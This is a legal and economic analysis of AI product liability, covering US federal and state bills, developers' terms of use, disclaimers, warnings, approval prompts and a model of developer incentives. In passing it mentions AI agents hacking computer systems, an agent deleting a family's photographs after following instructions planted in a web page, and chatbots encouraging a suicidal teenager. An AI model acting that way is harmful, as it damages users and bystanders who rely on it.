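A deployer is anyone who uses or operates an AI system, for business or privately. Deployers take on a developer's liability if they substantially modify the system, or if they intentionally misuse it and the misuse causes the harm. A modification is substantial only if the developer neither authorised nor reasonably expected it and it changes the system's purpose, function, design or manner of use. Fine-tuning on the developer's own service would rarely meet this test.

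A deployer may also be held liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. For example, if a clinic uses an agent from a foreign company with no assets in the United States, and a defect in the agent injures a patient, the clinic could have to pay as if it had developed the agent. It could then seek the money from the developer, though probably without much success. The rule gives businesses a good reason to buy from developers that can pay. Because the definition of deployer includes private users, the rule could also apply to someone who runs a foreign open-weight model at home, which the sponsors may not have intended.

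Foreign developers would have to appoint a representative in the United States to receive legal papers before offering their products there. The Attorney General could seek an injunction against a developer that did not, but this would do little about weights that people had already downloaded.

If the developer is in court and able to pay, the judge must release the deployer on request, unless the deployer modified or misused the system. If both contributed to the harm, each is "jointly and severally liable", but only for the portion it caused. These terms conflict, because joint and several liability normally means liability for the full amount. The sponsors' summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* (Senate Judiciary Committee), doesn't mention that each company is liable only for its portion. The difference would matter to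 a victim if one of the companies went bankrupt.

### Who could sue, and over what period

Individuals, groups of individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue in federal court. They could seek damages, lawyers' fees and an injunction, and the US Attorney General could also seek civil penalties. Each side in an American case normally pays its own lawyers, so recovering those fees could make a modest claim worth bringing.

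It is less clear whether companies could sue. The bill defines a claimant broadly enough to include them, but the section that creates the right to sue does not list them. If an agent deleted a company's database, the company might therefore have no claim of its own.

Claimants would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. This period would not run while a claimant was under 18. The bill sets no final deadline like the Directive's ten-year limit.

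The Act would apply to any case filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier. A person who discovered in 2024 that a chatbot had injured them could sue in 2027. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), the Supreme Court required Congress to say clearly when a law is retroactive, and the Act does. Developers would probably still challenge it as unconstitutional, especially if the government sought penalties for conduct that was lawful at the time.

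The bill would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could offer stronger protection. It would probably override a state law that gave developers immunity but leave in place California's test for design defects, which is more generous to plaintiffs. The bill contains no safe harbour. It restricts contract terms that waive liability, but does not amend Section 230 or settle which chatbot answers are protected speech.

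The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee on 29 September 2025, the day it was introduced, and it has not become law. It will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes first. Durbin is retiring then, so Hawley would need a new partner to reintroduce it.

### New bills on rogue agents

In autumn 2026, Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, proposed making the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable when their agents break into computer systems (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Supporters argued that liability would give AI companies more incentive to prevent such attacks, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's position conflicts with that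 of the White House and much of his own party.

A week later Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the CLAIM Act. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, says it aims to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. That could help organisations attacked by an escaped agent, because they may struggle to establish a duty of care under existing law.

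### Protection in exchange for disclosure

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect AI developers from lawsuits by clients who are harmed by an AI error when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses AI to serve them. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card, which describes the model and its tests, and a specification of how the model should behave. It would also have to tell professionals about known failures and update its documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new failure. The protection would not cover reckless or deliberate misconduct.

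A patient who received the wrong dose could still sue the doctor for malpractice. That is reasonable if the doctor could have checked the dose in a minute, but much less reasonable if the model detects patterns in scans that no doctor can see. The bill also rewards disclosure whether or not the model is safe. A developer that accurately reported that its model misses one tumour in ten would meet the condition just as well as one that reported a miss rate of one in a hundred. The bill would not affect most current chatbot cases, because the users dealt with the chatbot directly, with no professional involved.

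Illinois legislators considered a broader shield in 2026. SB 3444, which OpenAI supported, would protect developers of the largest models from liability for "critical harms", meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The protection would apply only if the developer had published a safety plan and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Victims could therefore still sue for negligence over an accident that seriously injured five people, but not over one that seriously injured 500. Supporters can argue that no company could pay for a disaster of that size, which may justify capping total damages but not denying victims any compensation.

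Under California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, private bodies approved by the state would have certified AI models, and certification would have given developers a defence against injury claims. The bill stalled that year. Rhode Island's S 358, also from 2025, instead proposed making developers strictly liable to people other than the model's users if the model did something that would make a human liable.

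### What federal override would do to injury claims

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws that regulate AI. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 in July. According to a document on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, the ban would have blocked lawsuits over wrongful deaths and mistaken diagnoses, because the Supreme Court treats product liability claims as a form of regulation.

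The Supreme Court has ruled both ways on whether a federal ban on state rules also blocks injury claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that a ban on additional state "requirements" for approved medical devices did block them. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), it held that a ban on state boat safety laws and regulations did not. A federal AI law that did not expressly preserve injury claims could therefore lead to years of litigation.

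An executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The privacy group EPIC has opposed each such move since and says that only Congress can override the states, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override burdensome state AI laws and to stop states penalising developers for other people's crimes. If "penalising" included damages, a law granting the second request could defeat claims like Vandana Joshi's over the Florida shooting. *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, a commentary on the plan, criticises it for leaving most other problems to existing law and the courts.

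Lawmakers can override state AI regulation without weakening liability. In *Be It Enacted*, published in Hyperdimensional, the policy writer Dean Ball proposed a three-year ban on some state AI laws, but his proposal would still have let courts apply ordinary law to AI, including the common law of negligence and product liability. The proposal's text, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, lists reinforcing the common law among its purposes.

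Congress has since moved towards narrower overrides. In June 2026 Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a draft that would have overridden state law for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). ArcaMax quotes the draft as targeting laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Ordinary negligence law does not fit that description well, since it applies to every industry. LawAI, a legal research institute, called the draft the best attempt so far but wanted a narrower override.

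The two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning transparency, outside audits or incident reports for catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that generally applicable laws and laws protecting children would remain, so most injury claims should survive. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action after the bill's referral to two House committees on 23 July.

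Under the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a licensed auditor would be immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it assessed, unless the claimant proves by clear and convincing evidence that the auditor's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Victims could still sue the developer. But an auditor that cannot be sued for carelessness has less reason to be strict, and the bill relies on government licensing to make up for this.

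In September, Senate negotiators considered a different approach, which would give AI companies a duty of care and let the commerce secretary ask for proof that they were taking reasonable steps (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also override state AI laws. A duty that only the government can enforce does not compensate victims, so they would be worse off if it replaced state injury law instead of adding to it.

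### The Anthropic draft

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, writes that the draft, like the FRONTIER Act, would override state laws on the most advanced models but exempt child safety laws.

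Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft bill "preserves the role of state common law on liability" and that the threshold for blocking a model does not excuse companies from paying for harm. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

However, Hashim reports that the draft would prevent state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. That could defeat advocacy groups' request for a California court to halt the development of new models. Cimino said Anthropic would revise the override and make it clearer that states keep a role in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model. Mowshowitz considers this inadequate without a much stronger federal standard.

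A federal law that overrides state AI laws can make injury claims harder to prove even if it preserves them. State laws that require safety plans and incident reports produce evidence about what a developer knew, and claimants would lose that evidence if the federal law required less.

### State laws already in force

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it caused the alleged harm autonomously. The law does not create a new claim or impose strict liability. Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or blame someone else. For example, if an attack led an agent to delete a folder, the agent's maker could not argue in its defense that the agent chose to delete it, but could argue that it had no way to foresee the attack. Utah has had a similar but narrower rule for breaches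 of its consumer protection laws since 2024.

California also lets users of companion chatbots sue operators directly. Under SB 243, in force since the same day, operators must have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users and must remind children to take breaks. A person injured by a breach can claim the higher of their actual loss or $1,000 per violation, without having to prove that the chatbot is a product.

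Other state laws leave enforcement to officials. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks, but does not let injured people sue over a breach. Texas protects companies that substantially follow NIST's framework for managing AI risks, but only in cases the attorney general brings under the state's AI law, so the protection does not block ordinary injury claims.

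| Measure | What it covers | Standard of liability | Safe harbour | Effect on state injury claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 strategy (abandoned) | Commercial software and services | Duty of care | Secure development practices | Undefined |
| AI LEAD Act (bill) | Almost any AI system, as a product | Reasonable care, broken promises and strict liability for dangerous defects | None | Adds a federal claim and allows stronger state law |
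| RISE Act (bill) | AI that professionals use for clients | No new liability | Publishing model information and known failures | Blocks many claims against developers |
| Illinois SB 3444 (bill) | The largest AI models | Intent or recklessness for critical harms | Publishing a safety plan and transparency report | Blocks negligence and strict liability claims after the largest disasters |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The most advanced models | No general liability to victims | Immunity for licensed auditors | Keeps most claims against developers |
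| Anthropic's draft | The most advanced models | Leaves damages to state law | None for injury claims, according to Anthropic | Keeps damages but restricts orders to suspend models |
| California AB 316 (in force) | AI that a defendant developed, modified or used | Existing state law | None | Removes the defence that AI acted autonomously |

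## What disclaimers, liability caps and warnings can achieve

AI developers already try to limit their liability with terms of use and notices that their products make mistakes. In the EU, these terms cannot reduce what a manufacturer owes an injured person under the Product Liability Directive. American courts often enforce them against customers who lost money, but rarely against people who were physically injured or never accepted the terms. In both the EU and the US, a warning is a weak defence if the developer could reasonably have removed the risk.

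| Device | Whom it binds | Where it usually fails |
|---|---|---|
| Excluding liability | The user who accepted the terms | Physical injury, and rights that consumers cannot sign away |
| Capping damages | The user who accepted the terms | Physical injury and deliberate harm |
| Indemnity, a promise by the customer to repay what the developer owes others | The customer, but not the victim | The customer has no money |
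| Warning of a risk | Nobody, though a user who ignores it may receive less | A safer design was reasonably available |

### Developers' current terms

For users outside Europe, OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) offer ChatGPT "as is" and cap damages at $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is higher. Someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240. If an agent deleted that person's photographs and a specialist charged $800 to restore them, the cap would leave at least $560 unpaid. OpenAI could argue that it owes nothing, because the terms also exclude damages for lost data.

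Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) set a lower cap, of $100 or six months' fees, and address agents directly. They make users responsible for all "Actions" that the software takes for them, and require users not to rely on an action without independently confirming its accuracy. This is difficult when the agent has already done something like delete a file. Anthropic's cap expressly covers negligence claims, while OpenAI's covers liability "under these Terms", so a claimant could argue that OpenAI's cap does not apply to claims outside the contract.

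OpenAI requires an indemnity only from businesses and organisations, while Anthropic's general terms require one from every user. If a user's agent harmed a neighbour, Anthropic could in theory ask the user to repay whatever the neighbour won from the company. But few consumers could pay, and a court might well refuse to enforce the term.

Other developers use similar language. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the consumer terms of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT as they stood in November 2025. Two people checked each service's documents against a list of 59 questions. All six services disclaimed warranties for both paying and non-paying users, and none promised accuracy. The researchers think such terms are probably unfair under EU consumer law, though no court has ruled on that.

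The yes-or-no coding omits some differences. For example, OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* promise reasonable skill and care, do not cap liability to consumers and preserve consumers' statutory rights.

| Terms | Most the developer agrees to pay | Notable exception |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, outside Europe | $100 or 12 months' fees | Applies only as far as local law allows |
| OpenAI, European consumers | No fixed maximum | Excludes some losses if OpenAI acted with professional diligence |
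| OpenAI, business use under the European terms | $100 or 12 months' fees | Applies only as far as local law allows |
| Anthropic, general consumer terms | $100 or six months' fees | Applies only as far as local law allows |
| Anthropic, UK consumers | £100 or six months' fees | No limit for death or injury caused by negligence |

ChatGPT makes the same mistakes in France as in the United States, so the differences between its terms in the two countries presumably reflect what each country's law allows. A liability cap that a court would strike out can still be useful to a developer, because a user who reads it may assume that suing is pointless.

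### What the EU ban covers

Article 15 of the Directive stops a manufacturer from excluding or limiting its liability to an injured person by contract. The European Union also forbids national laws that cap that liability. The 1985 directive let countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical items at €70 million or more, and Germany did so. Removing the cap could matter for AI because everyone who uses the same model is exposed to the same defect.

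The ban protects people even when they use a product for work. If the freelance designer whose laptop a defective agent ruined was using ChatGPT for client work, OpenAI's business cap would apply under its terms. The cap could not reduce the claim for the laptop, but it could still limit a claim for the lost client files, which the Directive does not cover.

In a similar mismatch, OpenAI's European terms exclude some losses if the company acted with professional diligence, but a manufacturer owes compensation under the Directive however careful it was. The terms avoid a direct conflict by adding that OpenAI does not limit its liability where doing so would be unlawful. A developer could not avoid the ban by demanding an indemnity from the injured user, because the user would then have to return the compensation.

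For other losses, consumers depend on other EU rules. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, an unfair standard term does not bind a consumer. A 2019 directive on digital content entitles consumers to have a faulty digital service fixed or, failing that, to pay less or cancel. Suppliers cannot contract out of this directive, but it leaves damages to national law. A person whose agent books the wrong flight may therefore have a claim against the agent's supplier, but the amount they can recover varies by country.

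### Contracts between businesses

Companies can still use indemnities to divide the cost of an injury among themselves without affecting the victim. Suppose an agent injures someone, the model's developer pays the victim €100,000, and the start-up that built the agent has promised to indemnify the developer. If the start-up has only €20,000 left, the developer bears the other €80,000. A developer that relies on indemnities therefore has a reason to check its customers' insurance, at least when it sells to small companies.

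Negotiating power largely determines these terms. A small company accepts OpenAI's *Business Terms* by signing up, whereas a large bank can usually negotiate. OpenAI's *Merchant Feed Terms of Service*, which cover shops that supply it with product listings, cap its total liability at $1,000 and require the shop to indemnify it.

Since 2023, several developers have promised to defend their business customers against copyright claims over their models' output. These promises do not cover injuries caused by a customer's agent. OpenAI's *Service Terms* also exclude test versions from all of its indemnities. Customers may therefore have the least protection for the features with the shortest safety record, such as agents released as previews.

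National law sets some limits on excluding liability. German courts review standard terms even in contracts between companies, and generally do not let a supplier use them to exclude liability for gross negligence. A supplier can sometimes avoid such rules by choosing another country's law. OpenAI's European terms apply California law to business use and require disputes to go to courts in San Francisco.

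American courts usually enforce indemnities between companies, but many states require especially clear wording if the customer is to pay for the developer's own negligence. In Texas, for example, the contract must say so expressly.

### Disclaimers and caps in the United States

Under the Uniform Commercial Code, goods usually carry an implied warranty of merchantability, a promise that they are fit for their ordinary purpose. A written disclaimer of this warranty has to be conspicuous and use the word "merchantability", which is one reason these clauses appear in capital letters. Phrases such as "as is" normally disclaim implied warranties too. Specific promises are harder to disclaim. If a company advertises that its agent never deletes files without asking, a general disclaimer further down the page will probably not cancel that statement.

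The Code also lets sellers limit damages, unless the limit is unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair. Courts presume that a limit is unconscionable when it covers physical injuries from consumer goods, but not when it covers commercial losses. Courts have often applied the Code to software licences. It is less clear whether the Code applies to a hosted model, because the customer receives no copy, but ordinary contract law also lets companies limit their liability for commercial losses.

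Product liability claims for physical injury are harder to exclude. In *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960), a woman was driving a new car her husband had bought when the steering failed. The New Jersey Supreme Court refused to enforce the manufacturer's disclaimer, partly because nearly every American car maker used the same one and buyers could not bargain over it. Pandit and colleagues found that all six AI services disclaim warranties, which would support a similar argument today.

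Under section 18 of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts, contract terms do not bar or reduce an otherwise valid product liability claim for harm to people when the product is new. The section does not protect property in the same way, so a liability cap might still defeat a claim for photographs deleted by an AI agent, even if a court accepted that the agent was a product.

Negligence claims are less predictable because many states let people waive them before a risky activity such as skydiving. California is stricter about services the public needs. In *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), its Supreme Court refused to enforce a release that a hospital had made a patient sign on admission. Lawyers for an injured user could compare a widely used chatbot to a hospital, but the comparison is weak while people can easily do without the chatbot. The same court held in *New England Country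 Foods v. VanLaw* (2025) that a contract cannot cap damages for wilful injury, even between two companies.

### People who never accepted the terms

A contract binds only the people who agree to it, with a few exceptions. A cyclist hit by a delivery robot has not accepted the terms of the model that steers it. Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her after long conversations with ChatGPT, had not accepted its terms either. Bystanders are therefore in a better position than customers, except when they have to prove a duty of care in a negligence case.

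When a user dies, the family may sue partly on the user's behalf and partly for its own loss. The user's contract can limit the first kind of claim, but states differ on whether it also limits the second.

Children can usually cancel contracts they made while under age, which weakens the terms in many chatbot cases, but companies may still try to enforce them. At a Senate hearing in September 2025, a mother testifying as Jane Doe said Character.AI had pushed her family's case into arbitration. She said the company relied on terms her son had supposedly accepted at 15, which capped its liability at $100.

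### Arbitration

An arbitration clause moves a dispute from a court to a private arbitrator, usually with no jury and very limited rights of appeal, but it does not reduce what the developer owes. OpenAI's terms for users outside Europe require arbitration of all but small claims and a few other disputes, unless the user opts out within 30 days of opening an account. Users also give up the right to bring or join a class action.

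For small losses, the ban on class actions may matter more than the liability cap. If an attack deleted the photographs of 3,000 American households, OpenAI's terms would require each household to file its own claim. When the same lawyers file at least 25 similar claims, the arbitration company handles them in batches of up to 50, so these claims would need at least 60 batches.

The Supreme Court made such clauses difficult to challenge in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), which held that federal arbitration law overrode California's rule against many class action bans. Users can still argue that they never agreed to the terms. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce terms that a website had only linked to at the bottom of its pages. Most AI developers now ask new users to accept the terms when they create an account, which makes that argument harder.

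In the EU, an arbitration agreement that a consumer accepts before a dispute arises generally cannot take away their right to go to court. OpenAI's European terms accordingly let consumers use their local courts.

The AI LEAD Act, a U.S. Senate bill, would give Americans similar protection. It would make a term unenforceable if it waived a right, ruled out a court or procedure, or "unreasonably" limited liability for harm the bill covers. This seems to include compulsory arbitration and bans on class actions. The bill does not define a reasonable limit. A $100 cap for a serious injury would surely be unreasonable, but a cap negotiated between two large companies might be allowed.

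The bill's restrictions also cover contracts between developers and deployers, but they do not expressly address a deployer's promise to indemnify a developer. Courts would have to decide whether making a small deployer pay for the developer's defects is an unreasonable limit on liability.

### When a warning is enough

A warning gives users information and leaves them to avoid the danger. Under the Restatement, a warning is enough when the manufacturer could not reasonably remove the risk and users can act on what they are told. The side effects of a useful medicine are the standard example. A chatbot maker might warn that a model has no information about events after a certain date, because users can easily look up recent news elsewhere.

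If a manufacturer can reasonably design a risk out of its product, the Restatement requires it to do so when a warning would leave a significant part of that risk in place. This is because some users never see the warning, and others are distracted or not motivated enough to follow it. An older edition suggested that a seller could assume people would read and follow its warnings, and some courts still rely on it.

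The Texas Supreme Court applied the newer approach in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire v. Martinez* (1998). A mechanic had tried to fit a 16-inch tyre to a slightly larger wheel, and the tyre exploded. A label on the tyre warned against doing this and showed a worker thrown into the air. The court still upheld a finding that the tyre was defective, because there was evidence that a safer design was available and that competitors already used it. It treated the warning as only one factor in judging the design.

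The position under the Directive is much the same. The court considers a product's instructions and presentation, but according to the European Union, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer cannot escape liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". A warning can still help the manufacturer show that the injured person was partly at fault, and a precise, prominent warning is much better evidence of this than a general notice.

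Security law is even stricter, because its duties apply whether or not anyone is hurt. In its March draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the European Commission said that manufacturers cannot transfer cybersecurity risk to users, and that user information cannot make up for shortcomings in a product's design. Manufacturers can use such information to support a secure design, for example by telling buyers that the product was built only for trusted environments.

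Schutzwerk's account of the adopted guidance illustrates the limit of warnings with a machine control system. Telling customers to use the system only in trusted networks does not replace a login on its control interface. The same reasoning would apply to an agent that browses the web. Its maker could not sensibly restrict it to trustworthy pages in the instructions, because people use it to visit unfamiliar pages.

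The Act makes some allowance for requirements that a product cannot meet because of its nature. Orrick explains that manufacturers of complex systems must then document the constraint, assess the risk and use other safeguards. An agent's maker might invoke this allowance for prompt injection. Even if an authority accepted that, the maker would have to limit the damage by other means, such as restricting what the agent can delete.

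### "May make mistakes" notices

Most chatbots display a short notice that they can make mistakes, but it doesn't describe which mistakes are likely or how serious they could be. A user who knows that a chatbot sometimes gets dates wrong may not know that it might also encourage a suicidal teenager, or delete a folder because of text on a web page. American courts usually expect a warning to describe the nature and seriousness of the danger.

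Developers could argue that they need not warn users that AI makes mistakes, because everyone now knows this and manufacturers have no duty to warn of obvious risks. That argument may defeat some failure-to-warn claims. It is much weaker against a design-defect claim, because the developer can still be expected to have removed an obvious danger.

A general notice works better when the dispute is about whether someone should have believed an answer. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because repeated warnings made it unreasonable to treat the answer as fact. A blog post, *Microsoft wrote the perfect confession and you'll pay the bill*, notes that the court also based its ruling on finding no negligence or malice by OpenAI and on Walters's admission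 that he had suffered no damages. The journalist had not believed the claim, so the case is a poor guide to what happens when a user trusts a wrong answer and is injured.

Notices also protect a company less when they contradict its marketing. In its consumer terms of October 2025, Microsoft described Copilot as being for entertainment purposes only, while promoting it as an assistant for everyday tasks. OpenAI forbids in its terms using answers about a person to make medical decisions about them, yet it launched a health feature in ChatGPT in January 2026. A developer that invites health questions can predict that people will act on the answers, so acting on them is a foreseeable use under the Directive.

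Some warnings are compulsory. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to tell the businesses that use them about known limitations.

### The decline of medical disclaimers

Developers' terms still disclaim accuracy, but the models have mostly stopped adding medical disclaimers to their answers. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 health questions and 1,500 medical images. For the questions, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 models to 0.97% for the 2025 models. For the images, it fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

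The researchers counted an answer as having a disclaimer only if the model indicated that it was not qualified to give medical advice. Telling the user to see a doctor was not enough, so the figures don't show that models stopped recommending doctors. They also leave out any permanent notice on a chatbot's screen. The fall in disclaimers is still too large to dismiss. Disclaimers were also relatively rare in answers about emergencies and drug interactions, where a mistake could do the most harm.

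The study did not establish why disclaimers declined. Developers may have considered the warnings less necessary because models had become more accurate on the medical images, or they may have dropped them because users find repeated warnings annoying. A claimant could use the decline as evidence that the developer knew how to add a warning and stopped doing so. The developer could answer that people learn to skip a disclaimer that appears on every reply.

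### Whether people read and heed them

Hardly anyone reads terms of use. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked 48,154 visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in every thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those left too quickly to have read much of it.

In an experiment reported in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join an invented social network whose terms required users to give up their first-born child as payment. Nearly all of them missed the clause, which suggests that a safety warning placed only in the terms will protect almost nobody. Failing to read the terms does not make them invalid, since courts routinely enforce unread contracts.

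Warnings that appear at the moment of danger work better. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million security warnings in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Chrome users ignored 70% of warnings about a website's security certificate, while Firefox users ignored about a third. Users of both browsers ignored a quarter or less of malware and phishing warnings. The results suggest that a warning's design matters a great deal, though the two browsers' users may also have differed in other ways.

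There is similar evidence for AI. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI expressed doubt about an answer in the first person, people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some of its wrong answers. This kind of warning is more useful than a permanent notice because it appears only when the model's confidence is low, but it fails when the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

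### Asking the user to approve each action

An agent that asks for approval before acting combines a warning with a safeguard, because the user learns of a risk and the agent cannot continue until the user agrees. A developer can present this as a safer design. Whether a court accepts that will depend on what the user sees and how often.

A request for approval to "permanently delete 11,000 photographs" would probably have saved the Munich family's pictures. A request to run a line of code might not have, because few parents could tell what the code did. Even an expert would develop approval fatigue if asked a hundred times a day.

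Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 93% of permission requests. That does not prove they are careless, since most of an agent's actions are harmless and deserve approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some had apparently switched from approving actions in advance to supervising the agent as it worked. Most of these users are programmers, who are better able to supervise a coding agent than a family is to supervise a home assistant.

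Under the Restatement, a claimant could accept that the agent asked for approval and still argue that a better design was available. The agent could have kept the deleted photographs recoverable, or worked in a restricted area without access to the storage drive. Both precautions work even if the user approves the wrong request. The developer would have a stronger defence if it had required approval only for the few actions that nobody can undo, and had tested whether ordinary users understood the question.

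## How liability changes a developer's choices

A developer that wants to keep its costs down can reduce the harm its product causes or limit how much of that harm it has to pay for, and it will choose whichever is cheaper. Disclaimers are often much cheaper than redesigning an agent, so the effect of liability depends on whether disclaimers are legally effective and how much of their losses victims could recover without them.

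### The accident model

Steven Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2005), a survey by a Harvard economist, sets out the standard economic model of accidents. Society wants to minimise the cost of precautions plus the expected harm:

x + p(x)·H

Let x be spending on precautions, p(x) the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, and H the harm if one happens. A company that has to pay for all the harm it causes has an expected total cost of x + p(x)H. It therefore adds precautions until another dollar spent on them would reduce expected harm by less than a dollar.

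Companies seldom expect to pay for everything. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), the company multiplies the harm by the chance that someone sues, and ignores any harm beyond its own assets. A simpler version combines all such gaps in one number, s, the share of the harm that the developer expects to pay. The developer then minimises:

x + s·p(x)·H

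Its incentive matches society's interest when s is 1. Several things lower s:

- Some victims never sue, perhaps because their loss is small or they don't know that software caused it.
- Some sue but cannot prove a defect or a causal link.
- The law does not cover some losses, such as most purely financial loss.
- Valid disclaimers and caps limit what victims can recover.
- The company may go bankrupt before it has paid.

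These gaps compound. Suppose the law leaves out a fifth of the harm, victims never claim for a quarter of the rest, and a third of the claims fail for lack of proof. The developer then pays for only 40% of the harm, even if it disclaims no liability and can afford to pay every successful claim.

The Munich family's deleted photographs illustrate two of these gaps. The German rules ignore sentimental value, and suing could cost more than the family would recover. Shavell gives an irreplaceable photo album as an example of a loss that has no market price but should still count towards the developer's incentive. The family would also have no reason to consider that suing might make other developers more careful.

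In principle, courts could make up for victims who don't sue by raising damages. If only half the victims sue, doubling the damages makes the developer's total payment equal the total harm. But the court would have to know what share of victims had not sued, and the EU Directive provides for compensation, not multiples of it.

### Choosing between a design fix and disclaimers

The following figures are illustrative. An agent has a 10% chance of causing $100 million of harm, and its developer expects to pay 80% of any harm. A design fix costs $4 million and cuts the chance of harm to 3%. Disclaimers cost $0.2 million in legal work and, if valid, cut the developer's share to 30%. The table gives the total expected cost of each choice in millions of dollars.

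| Choice | Disclaimers valid | Disclaimers void | Disclaimers void and s only 0.4 | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 8.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 10.0 |
| Design fix | 6.4 | 6.4 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
| Disclaimers | 3.2 | 8.2 | 4.2 | 10.2 |
| Both | 5.1 | 6.6 | 5.4 | 7.2 |

The fix is best for society because it prevents $7 million of expected harm for $4 million. But if disclaimers are valid, the developer uses them instead of fixing the agent. The disclaimers cost $0.2 million and prevent no harm, but they move $5 million of expected loss from the developer to the victims.

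In this example, the developer saves money by choosing the fix only if it expects to pay for more than about 57% of the harm. If disclaimers are void, it chooses the fix. But if it expects to pay for only 40% of the harm even then, it does nothing. Banning disclaimers is therefore not enough when claimants cannot prove their cases or the law excludes much of their loss.

Disclaimers often bind users but not bystanders, so the result also depends on who is hurt. If bystanders suffer half the harm, the developer's average share with disclaimers is 55%, and the developer still doesn't make the fix. If bystanders suffer 60% of the harm, the share rises to 60%, and the developer both uses disclaimers and makes the fix.

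The economic model leaves out the customers a developer might lose after an accident. Shavell shows that liability would be unnecessary if buyers could see how dangerous each company's product was, because they would pay less for the dangerous ones. But people choosing an agent can't easily tell how often it would follow instructions hidden in a web page, and bystanders can't put this pressure on a developer because they aren't buying the agent.

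### When several companies could prevent the harm

Most agents combine the work of several companies. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Shavell's approach to this supply chain and warns that any company that bears no liability will invest too little in safety.

Sharing the liability can also weaken the incentive. Suppose the model's developer and the agent's builder each expect to pay 40% of the harm in the example above. The fix would save each of them $2.8 million, so neither would spend $4 million on it alone. Together they would save $5.6 million, more than the fix costs. They could agree to split the cost, but a start-up that has accepted a large developer's standard terms may have no chance to negotiate.

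### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, a developer that takes reasonable care pays nothing, even if an accident happens. If a court decided that reasonable care included the $4 million fix, the developer would make the fix whenever it expected to pay more than 40% of the harm for omitting it. The threshold was higher under strict liability, at 57%, because the developer still has to pay for accidents that happen despite the fix.

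Negligence can therefore give a stronger incentive at the same value of s, but s may well be lower under negligence because claimants must also prove that the developer was careless.

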